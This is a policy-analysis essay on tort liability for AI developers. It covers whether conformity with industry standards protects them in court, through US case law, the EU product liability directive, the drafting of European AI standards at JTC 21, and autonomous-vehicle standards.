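Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. A court can find that releasing a dangerous product was itself careless, even if nobody knew how to make it safer. Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended a model's dangerous behavior as impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks a developer who tried this defense would invite punitive damages. He also points out that judges often relax the rules on causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In failure-to-warn cases, for instance, some presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning.

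Weil's proposal would probably need legislation. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and that they seldom apply strict liability for such activities to a manufacturer after a product has left its control. An influential summary of American tort law also excludes activities in common use from this category, and frontier AI may come to fit that description as more companies build powerful models.

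### Hindsight, insurance and the incentive to write standards

Supporters of stronger protection object to both camps. Once a disaster has happened, it looks more predictable than it was, and jurors may blame a developer for missing something that no one had noticed. This objection is strongest against letting a jury decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan grants that mistakes and legal costs could discourage useful releases even under negligence, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss more weak claims early. Strict liability avoids part of the problem because jurors don't judge the developer's conduct. But Weil's punitive damages would create a harder version of the problem, since someone would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never occurred.

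The difficulty of getting insurance is a problem mainly for Weil's argument. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none for the disasters that concern him most. They might refuse to cover a developer, or charge so much that compulsory insurance worked as a ban. Someone who shares his view of the danger could reply that the public should not have to bear a risk that no insurer will accept. That reply is less convincing if the risk is in fact small and insurers refuse because they know too little about it.

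Possible bankruptcy also weakens strict liability. If a large disaster would already bankrupt a developer, strict liability gives it no further financial reason to avoid an even larger one. Under negligence, Ramakrishnan argues, extra care might still save the developer, because a jury could find that it had done enough. The company's lawyers can tell its executives that following or exceeding best practice offers some protection from ruin. They can't make that argument under strict liability, so compliance staff would probably have less influence. Weil's punitive damages are meant to address this problem by making developers pay before such a disaster, but they depend on a smaller accident happening first.

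The most important objection for standards is that if conformity earns a company little or nothing in court, it has less reason to send engineers to a drafting committee, or to publish rules that plaintiffs will quote. Marchant's observation that no maker of autonomous vehicles had publicly committed to the safety standards is some evidence for this. Evidence against it comes from factories. Workers' compensation pays injured employees whether or not the employer was careless, and by Philo's account it led industries to write safety codes and follow them. Companies that pay for every accident save money by preventing accidents, and a shared code can be a cheap way to learn how. The comparison is imperfect because those employers, unlike AI developers, controlled the places where people got hurt and had long experience of how it happened.

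### Where the positions part

All these positions, from Ball's safe harbor to Weil's strict liability, differ on four points.

There is disagreement about how much protection conformity already gives. Hurwitz and Lu found that parties often dispute whether the jury should hear about a standard at all, and Pennsylvania keeps such evidence out of strict-liability design cases. If firms already get substantial credit for conforming, a new statute would add less than its supporters say, and the lack of one would explain less about why firms hold back.

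Commentators also disagree about who controls the content of standards. Marchant relies on open committees, and Ball relies on licensed certifiers that are independent of industry. Philo thought the companies' interest in profit shaped the standards. The question matters less to Weil, because under strict liability a lenient standard can't defeat a victim's claim.

A committee's independence from industry doesn't determine whether its standard is demanding enough to measure care. A standard can also be strict about the wrong thing. In the tugboat case, Hand gave no weight to a federal statute on radio transmitters for calling for help, because the tugs had needed receivers.

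Finally, writers disagree about how legal protection would affect what companies do. Marchant and Ball expect it to draw firms into safety programs they would otherwise avoid. Philo's account suggests it would let weak codes stay weak. Ramakrishnan thinks a chance of avoiding liability is enough to keep companies interested in best practice. Weil thinks companies will take the most care when they expect to pay for all the harm they cause.

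## How courts treat conformity with industry standards

Whether AI developers need more legal credit for following industry standards depends partly on how much courts would already give them. Few courts have considered this question for AI, so the best guide is how judges have ruled in cases about older products, such as ladders, trucks and forklifts.

### What 107 cases can show

Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for decisions that used phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", or that named standards bodies in arguments about safer designs. They read the results and kept the 107 decisions that substantively discussed how a standard affected the case. They then outlined their findings and gave the outline and the case survey to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft for them to revise. To catch invented material, they told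 the model in one prompt that its work contained at least one false citation and asked it to find an example.

At least one error remains, in a footnote that merges a Pennsylvania case and a New York federal case into a single decision from a Michigan court. The error doesn't affect the main finding, but a lawyer should check any citation before relying on it.

The main finding was that conformity with a standard almost never won a case for the defendant by itself, and that a violation was rarely enough by itself for the plaintiff to win. The researchers were most surprised by how often the parties fought over evidence, including whether an expert had applied a standard properly. In one Kentucky case, a federal judge excluded an expert on warnings who had mentioned a safety standard but never applied it to the product.

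Hurwitz and Lu use their sample to identify recurring questions and say it is too small for econometric analysis. It also contains only reported decisions, so it misses most settlements and many jury verdicts. If companies that conform tend to settle for less, or get sued less often, these cases would not show it. The survey is therefore better evidence about the legal rule than about how much money conformity saves.

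Settlements are already limiting court rulings on AI. In May 2025, a federal judge let the main claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot. The parties reportedly settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule.

### Negligence: a private code and a public permit

In negligence claims, courts usually treat standards as non-binding evidence. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a federal case in Michigan under maritime law, the judge considered the National Electrical Safety Code, a private standard, and the company's internal standards. Both were relevant to whether the company had taken due care, but neither bound the court, which called industry standards "mere evidence" of negligence.

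The company had also violated a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and the judge treated that violation differently. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred can itself establish carelessness. The permit had legal force, so violating it contributed to a finding of negligence per se.

In the chatbot case, the family could not win just by showing that the company had departed from ISO/IEC 42001, unless a statute or regulation had made the standard mandatory.

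### Design defects: a pickup truck in California

Courts disagree more about design-defect claims in strict liability.

William Jae Kim and his wife argued that his 2005 Toyota Tundra was defective because stability control, which brakes individual wheels to help a driver keep control, was only an optional extra, but a jury found for Toyota. Kim was driving down a mountain road in the rain when, by his account, an oncoming vehicle crossed into his lane. He swerved, lost control and went off a cliff, and his injuries left him quadriplegic. The couple's expert put the cost of including stability control at $300 to $350 per truck. A Toyota manager testified that one of the company's engineers had recommended making it standard, and that none of Toyota's competitors offered it on their 2005 pickups, even as an option.

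In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (Kruger, 2018), the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict and explained what evidence of industry practice can prove. A manufacturer may not use it to argue that it acted reasonably and is therefore not liable, because every product on the market may share the same defect. But California's risk-benefit test requires jurors to compare a design's dangers with the cost and feasibility of the alternatives, and competitors' designs and trade associations' technical standards may reflect research into that balance.

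Even when courts admit evidence that a product conformed with industry standards, it is not conclusive, because a whole industry may have lagged behind, as Judge Learned Hand wrote of tugboats without radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. The party offering the evidence must first connect it to causation or to the design's risks and benefits. The judge can exclude it if it would mislead the jury, and must explain its limited purpose to jurors if the other side asks.

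Justice Dato agreed with the result but worried that jurors would treat other companies' choices as a substitute for the facts behind them. He compared this to telling a jury that a product had earned the Good Housekeeping Seal without explaining the criteria. He thought courts should admit the evidence only if the defendant can show that the other manufacturers weighed the relevant risks and benefits.

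Under the reasoning in *Kim*, a company that defends its chatbot by citing certification to a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 would have to show what the certificate reveals about the chatbot's design. That may be very little, because the standard contains no judgment about how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager.

### Design defects: a scaffold in Pennsylvania

Michael Sullivan was seriously injured when he fell through the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold. He argued that a user could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. The trial judge barred the manufacturer's expert from testifying that the design met standards from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and rules from the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA. When the jurors asked to examine a scaffold, defense counsel covered its ANSI and OSHA labels with exhibit stickers. The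 jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the verdict in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Mundy, 2023). Justice Mundy reasoned that evidence of conformity "does not prove any characteristic of the product". It shows only that some organization would approve of it, which is not what the jury has to decide. The manufacturer can still generally present the physical features that made the scaffold compliant. In the chatbot case, the company could probably show jurors how its crisis-detection system worked, but not the certificate.

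Only three of the six justices joined Mundy's opinion. A fourth agreed with the outcome mainly because the manufacturer had not put enough in the record to show that the standards were relevant. Chief Justice Todd and one colleague dissented. DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court affirms ban on industry and government standards evidence* (2024) points out that an opinion without a majority is not binding precedent in Pennsylvania, although the 1987 decision that first imposed the ban remains in place.

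Todd objected that plaintiffs may introduce evidence that a product violated a standard, while defendants may not introduce evidence that it complied. But if the plaintiff brings up standards, the defendant may respond with its own evidence. The defendant may also use evidence of compliance against a negligence claim, which gives plaintiffs a reason to drop that claim, and Sullivan withdrew his at trial.

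Few states follow Pennsylvania. Marchant quotes a defense lawyer who called it the only state that bars defendants, but not plaintiffs, from using this evidence. Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States* counts one other state with a ban. Both could be right if the other state bars the evidence for both sides. The scaffold's manufacturer told the court that at least 45 states admit the evidence. Sullivan counted only fourteen other states whose highest courts had allowed it, and only in certain circumstances.

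### Meeting a regulation is not enough either

Obeying a government safety rule usually gives a company only limited protection beyond what it would get from following a private standard. The American Law Institute, a private organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts may choose to adopt. Under its 1998 Restatement on product liability, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the court should take that into account, but a jury may still find a defect.

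Congress has provided by statute that meeting federal vehicle safety standards does not exempt a company from common-law liability. A federal judge in Pennsylvania relied on that statute in *Kagan v. Harley-Davidson* (2008). The jury could consider evidence of compliance, but compliance did not bar the claim.

It would be odd for a private standard to protect a company more than a binding federal rule does. The Restatement's commentary gives industry practice about the same weight as compliance with such a rule. A manufacturer may cite industry practice to dispute whether a safer design was practicable, but this evidence is "not necessarily dispositive".

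A legislature can change how courts treat conformity with standards, and this sometimes gives a private standard more legal weight. A Michigan statute presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the relevant standards of the responsible federal agency. In *Mutual Insurance v. Royal Appliance* (2004), a federal appeals court applied the presumption in part because OSHA had adopted standards from UL. OSHA's adoption gave the UL standards their extra legal force.

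### What makes a standard count for more

Marchant finds that courts generally give more weight to standards from recognized bodies such as ISO, IEEE and SAE than to those that a few companies create for themselves. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal judge in Georgia examined how ISO develops its standards and found them trustworthy enough for the jury to consider, but would not tell jurors that violating one automatically proved carelessness. By the same reasoning, guidance from a group such as the Frontier Model Forum would probably start with less credibility than an ISO standard, and a developer's own policy would start with even less.

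The makeup of a committee can matter too, although courts have not settled how. Marchant reads the Wisconsin ladder case as saying that the standard failed as evidence of industry custom because the committee included outsiders. Hurwitz and Lu emphasize the doubts in the same decision about whether the committee represented a broad enough cross-section. A company might therefore worry about having too many outsiders on a committee or too few, depending on which reading it relied on.

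An industry standard is more useful as a defense when the industry has widely adopted it. In *Alderman v. Wysong & Miles* (1986), a case about a metal-bending machine, a Florida appeals court refused to accept ANSI standards as proof of what the industry considered due care, because the industry as a whole did not recognize them. But it allowed the manufacturer to use them as evidence that the design was sound and to challenge the plaintiff's expert. If an AI developer adopts a demanding standard before its competitors do, a court could likewise accept the standard for some purposes but not as proof of what the industry considers due care.

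Even a respected, widely used standard is little help if it doesn't address the danger that caused the injury. Montana's highest court recognized this as a reason to exclude a standard in *Lutz v. National Crane* (1994). Courts also ask whose conduct the standard governs. Some judges have refused to consider OSHA rules in suits against manufacturers because those rules apply to employers. Hurwitz and Lu expect similar disputes over AI, where one company may train a model, another may build a chatbot on it and a third may offer the chatbot to the public. A standard for the company that trains the model may give the others little guidance on supervising its use.

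A standard's date affects what it can prove. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's highest court held that an IEEE standard published in 1975 did not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. Yet in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later ANSI standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. AI developers often update a model after its release, so the parties may first have to agree on which version and which month the jury should judge.

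Custom is persuasive largely because it reflects lessons from years of use and accidents. New AI standards lack that experience, and Hurwitz and Lu point out that a standard written before it exists can't offer the same assurance, even if the committee was careful and independent.

### Punitive damages

Conformity protects companies most against punitive damages. In *Drabik v. Stanley-Bostitch* (1993), a federal appeals court said that evidence of compliance with industry standards and custom "serves to negate conscious disregard". In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a claim for punitive damages before trial because the forklift met both ANSI standards and OSHA rules.

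A dismissal like that removes the least predictable part of the possible award and weakens the plaintiff's position in settlement talks. Even in Pennsylvania, a trial court in 2010 let Toyota use industry standards to contest punitive damages. A company there may therefore be able to show jurors this evidence when they consider punishment, even though it could not use the evidence to defend the product's design.

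David Owen, a leading scholar of punitive damages, argued in 1982 that compliance with a universal industry custom should normally be conclusive proof of good faith. Courts have not gone that far. Marchant collects several decisions in which judges were willing to allow punitive damages despite compliance:

- In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), a Georgia appeals court allowed them where there was evidence that the company had resisted safer designs for purely economic reasons. A later case overruled that decision on another point.
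- In *Pfeiffer v. Eagle Manufacturing* (1992), a federal judge in Kansas applied the same principle to a manufacturer that met industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people.
- In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), Tennessee's highest court said that evidence of a conscious disregard for serious risks could "in some rare cases" outweigh proof that the company had followed common practice.

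Marchant calls these exceptions narrow, and for most manufacturers they probably are. They could be wider for AI developers, because they test their models for dangerous behavior and often publish the failures that remain. Suppose the chatbot company's own tests had shown that the product sometimes encouraged self-harm during long conversations. If the company released it anyway without a warning, it could not use the certificate to rebut the claim that it knew of the danger. If it had rejected a fix because users would spend less time on the app, the family could compare that choice to the one in *Moseley*.

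### Europe's new product liability rules

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 replaces a product liability law from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones. The directive defines software as a product, even when people use it through the cloud. This largely prevents AI developers from arguing that software isn't a product, as they still can in the United States. People don't have to prove that the company was careless, and they can also claim for medically recognized psychological harm.

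Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the relevant safety requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after release. Meeting the requirements therefore helps the company but doesn't guarantee that a court will find the product safe enough.

Article 10 requires a court to presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The court must do the same if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The malfunction rule resembles the one Ramakrishnan proposes for American courts. In technically complex cases, the court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage,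 if proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but complying with safety requirements does not create a presumption that its product was safe.

Harmonized standards are voluntary, so departing from one does not automatically trigger the presumption of a defect. The claimant has to show that the product violated the underlying legal requirement. Article 11 excuses a company from liability if obeying legal requirements caused the defect. That defense would probably not cover a defect caused by following a harmonized standard, because the company could have met the legal requirements in another way.

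The directive also has a state-of-the-art defense, which requires the company to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Following common industry practice or a committee's written standard is not enough by itself. The defense would fail if published research had revealed a danger that the standard overlooked. The relevant period extends beyond the original release if the company still controls the product, for instance through software updates.

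The AI Act's presumption of conformity does not change this. As Hurwitz and Lu note, it "is not itself a tort standard". A European court could accept that the chatbot met every requirement of the AI Act and still find it less safe than a teenager's family was entitled to expect.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Some differences between countries will remain because Article 18 lets member states withhold the state-of-the-art defense under certain conditions. Negligence claims stay under each country's own rules, so the value of a certificate in those cases will still depend on where the injured person sues.

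## Who writes the standards at ISO, IEEE and the European bodies

The federal judge in *Bhoodai* found ISO standards trustworthy enough for a jury after looking at how ISO develops them. If other judges treat AI standards the same way, lawyers on both sides will want to know who wrote the text, who voted for it and who paid for their time. Some standards bodies make this much easier to find out than others.

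### Getting a seat and a vote

National standards bodies cast the votes at ISO and at the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, so a company that wants influence has to start at the national level. It pays a membership fee to the national body and asks to join the "mirror committee" that settles the country's position. A company with branches in several countries can do this in each of them, as a former staff member of the European consumer organization BEUC explained in *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Google can therefore send people to several national committees and have them support the same position, while a small German firm gets one seat in Germany.

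Corporate Europe Observatory's press release *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) gives figures for three national AI committees whose membership the group could obtain. People representing corporate interests made up 56 percent of the French committee, 50 percent of the British one and 58 percent of the Dutch one. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

IEEE is stricter about balancing interests and caps each interest category at one-third. Voting by country does not group people by interest and relies on each national committee to balance its own members.

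The membership fee is a small part of what participation requires. Experts usually pay for their own travel, and the work takes years. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told Corporate Europe Observatory that following the meetings and collecting her members' comments was a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

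EU law gives four organizations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, the right to take part in European standardization, but without a vote. The EU also funds them. The European Commission says its operating grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. These grants have to cover all kinds of standards, not just those for AI.

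### Holding the pen

Most committee members write very little. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and that at most five wrote the standards.

According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, a group often starts a draft with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can submit it. The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. In a lawsuit, such a company might be able to show full conformity from the day of publication, even though the standard had not made its product any safer.

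Chairs and editors also have influence. When Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation in January 2025, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify an editor for seven of the ISO/IEC standards that the European committee was drawing on, and six of those editors represented companies.

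A chair can't simply impose an employer's view. The rules require the head of a national delegation, for example, to present the position that the national committee agreed on. But one expert said that a delegate can abstain in a way that encourages everyone else to object, or ask for a clarification at a useful moment. A record of the votes would not show that kind of influence.

### Two proven cases of manipulation

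Courts have found that companies manipulated American standards. The US Supreme Court decided two such cases in the 1980s, both under antitrust law.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the society's safety code for boilers, which most states had written into law. The code required a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until a smaller company, Hydrolevel, took away an important customer with a version that included a time delay.

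A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, helped draft a letter asking the society whether a time delay was acceptable. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter, and the society's staff passed it to the same chairman to answer. His reply, on the society's stationery, suggested that a delay could be dangerous. McDonnell & Miller used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

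McDonnell & Miller and the insurer settled. The society went to trial and lost. The Supreme Court upheld its liability because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it. The Court reasoned that the society's reputation made the letter so damaging, and that holding the society liable would encourage it to police its committees.

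*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the manipulation of a vote on the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and wanted the code to permit it. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting.

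Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. The recruits included Allied Tube's sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses, and organizers at the meeting used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the voting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel group had not broken the rules, although it had circumvented them.

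A jury found Allied Tube liable. The association was not a defendant. Allied Tube argued that it had only lobbied, which antitrust law generally protects when the target is a government. It said the association resembled a legislature because so many governments adopted its code. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body and some of its voters had a financial interest in keeping a competitor out. The Court allowed companies to argue for their products on the merits, but it would not protect a company that had packed the meeting.

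In both cases, a competitor lost sales because of the manipulation and could afford to sue, and its lawsuit exposed the letters and payments. A standard that is too lenient may suit every company on the committee, and the people it endangers will usually learn of it only after someone has been injured, if at all. Both cases also involved keeping a rival's product off the market, so they are better evidence that companies can capture a standards process than that they do so to weaken safety rules.

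### Article 40 and the committee behind Europe's AI standards

The European AI standards matter more than most because, under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems that conform to them are presumed to comply with the law. High-risk systems include many of those used in schools, workplaces and critical infrastructure. Conforming to part of a standard also brings the presumption, as the European Commission noted in its request for the standards, but the presumption doesn't cover requirements that the standard leaves out. For most high-risk systems, the company can assess its own conformity.

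In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee the two bodies had set up in 2021.

Earlier harmonized standards dealt mainly with health and safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI standards must also help protect fundamental rights, including the right not to be discriminated against. Engineers can measure how much more often a hiring system rejects women than men, but deciding how large a difference is acceptable is a political judgment. Giorgi asked why the EU would leave such judgments to private parties with a financial interest in the outcome.

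### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list of 143 people. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others named in members' posts, and found a few more through conference biographies.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
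| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 percent. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, while most European companies had one.

The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. It saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention the committee online. That is questionable, because consultants can attract clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, while civil servants have less to gain from doing so.

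In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission at first accepted that industry still supplied most of the participants, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It said that the committee had more than 200 registered experts and that civil society was much better represented than in other work on product safety.

A year later, the Commission gave a different account, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that outsiders can't access, and the Commission did not say how many people answered or who counted as independent.

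How consultants are classified could explain much of the disagreement. In Corporate Europe Observatory's own figures, companies' share falls to 38 percent if consultants count as independent. Whether they are independent depends on who pays them, and they don't have to disclose their clients publicly. One experienced participant described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager".

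### Did companies weaken the text?

Companies can hold a majority on a committee without weakening its standard, because they disagree with one another and their engineers may know best which safeguards work. The nearest thing to evidence about an actual text comes from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the company in the chatbot case relied on.

A Microsoft employee edited that standard at the international level and later became JTC 21's editor for the same subject. According to an unnamed expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard for the AI Act. Other members objected that the standard covered an organization's processes, while the Act regulates products. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

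The Commission sided with the critics and ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that the standard treats risk as a matter for the organization, while the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The unnamed expert said the ISO definition of risk would have let firms weigh people's rights against "opportunity and profit", and that nobody had challenged it at SC 42.

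Companies did not get their way in this dispute. JTC 21 wrote a separate European standard, borrowing from the international one where the two were compatible. The episode does not show that anyone at ISO set out to weaken the definition of risk, since a standard meant to help managers run an organization would naturally define risk from the organization's point of view. The family's lawyers in the chatbot case could still cite the Commission's assessment. An American court would not have to follow it, but it supports their argument that the certificate provides little information about danger to teenagers.

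Mélanie Gornet's doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), offers another explanation for weak standards. Gornet interviewed JTC 21 experts about how they drafted and negotiated standards. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part and were often frustrated. She concluded that multinational companies were overrepresented and had considerable influence.

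But she also found that the emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver quickly. In her account, standards bodies avoided hard choices about values by keeping their texts general, so the main standard on trustworthy AI risked largely repeating the law it was meant to make precise. A committee with no company employees might do the same. Whatever the cause, a vague standard is a problem for someone injured by an AI system, because a company can more easily claim to have met it.

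To show that a company had weakened a clause, a researcher would need the successive drafts, the comments on them and the names of the commenters. In Europe, these are mostly confidential.

### Secrecy and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work. Its code of conduct bars participants who use information from outside the official minutes from revealing other participants' identities or employers without consent. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which a JTC 21 task group produces to widen participation, carries a notice that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

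Finished standards usually cost money, and so can drafts. Germany's national body, DIN (2026), listed the draft AI quality management standard from €149.80. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that harmonized standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones at issue. The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants.

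Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025. Her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, questioned its earlier statement that it was not responsible for what standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The Court of Justice had said in 2016 that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

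The Commission replied in February 2026 that it did monitor the work. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a reasonable objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them. The Commission said it did not hold information about these conflicts. The platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

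CEN and CENELEC responded separately, saying that they had done more to inform people than was customary for other standards. They cited a website, a LinkedIn group, the newsletter (about 500 subscribers) and a public enquiry on each finished draft.

In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), Anjinho wrote that important issues remained and asked for a meeting about whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

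The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on November 25, 2026. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed the standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether companies had too much influence within JTC 21.

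### Faster drafting and later deadlines

By the time of the inquiry, CEN and CENELEC had missed the standards' original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August. In October, their technical boards adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. JTC 21 would form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could make final comments on each draft before it went to a public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the standard could skip the formal vote that normally follows.

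CEN and CENELEC said this kept the process open, since national members and stakeholders could still comment. But the plan gave more power to the few people already doing most of the drafting. It also weakened the enquiry, because comments on a standard that skipped the vote would have to wait for the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a gap that a commenter had already pointed out, and it would still carry a presumption of conformity if the Commission approved it.

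The delays helped change the law. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In June, the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them, and the Council gave final approval by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). These rules now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery from August 2, 2028. The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complained that the EU had mostly given itself more time.

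CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management systems, on July 12, 2026, and it took effect as a harmonized standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It fills the role that some companies had wanted for ISO/IEC 42001. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing updated on October 21, listed all the other standards for the Act as still under development. A draft on risk management had gone out for enquiry in May.

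The process may change again. Adach (2026) reported in October, in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardization to replace the 2012 one.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The standards the Commission had requested by October 2026 cover high-risk systems. It had not requested any for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and instead points their developers to a voluntary Code of Practice.

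Independent experts chaired the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organizations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. But Corporate Europe Observatory reported that model developers could discuss the content with the chairs and vice-chairs in dedicated workshops that other stakeholders did not attend. It predicted that the developers would do most of the work.

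That report discusses only the first draft, so it documents the companies' better access but not what they gained from it. The Code is easier to study than JTC 21's standards because the Commission published successive drafts, which anyone can compare. A change in the companies' favor still wouldn't be enough to show that their lobbying caused it, since the chairs might have made it for other reasons. Meta refused to sign the final text, published in July 2025, complaining that it went beyond the AI Act.

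The Code also gives developers less legal protection than a harmonized standard does. They can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but it carries no presumption of conformity.

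## Autonomous vehicles: standards written by industry and tested in crash lawsuits

The European Commission can deny legal effect to an AI standard it finds inadequate. American regulators have largely left automated driving to private standards, and no official has to approve a standard before a company cites it in court. Tesla cited such a standard to the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the trial over a fatal Autopilot crash.

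### The gap that federal regulators left

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the binding federal safety standards for cars, including those for brakes and airbags. As of Marchant's July 2025 survey, the agency had written none for how well software must drive. Repeatable tests were difficult to devise, and the agency also worried that an early standard could "inadvertently provide an unreliable sense of security". Car companies feared that a standard might freeze the technology because NHTSA updates its rules slowly.

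Administrations of both parties have relied on voluntary measures. In 2018, the Transportation Department under President Trump praised private standards as flexible and quick to respond to innovation. The Biden administration, in its last days, proposed a program based on voluntary commitments from manufacturers. In September 2025, the department announced plans to amend several existing standards for vehicles without manual controls, but those standards cover equipment such as wipers and gear selectors. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill on automated driving, in 2017, but the Senate never voted on its own version.

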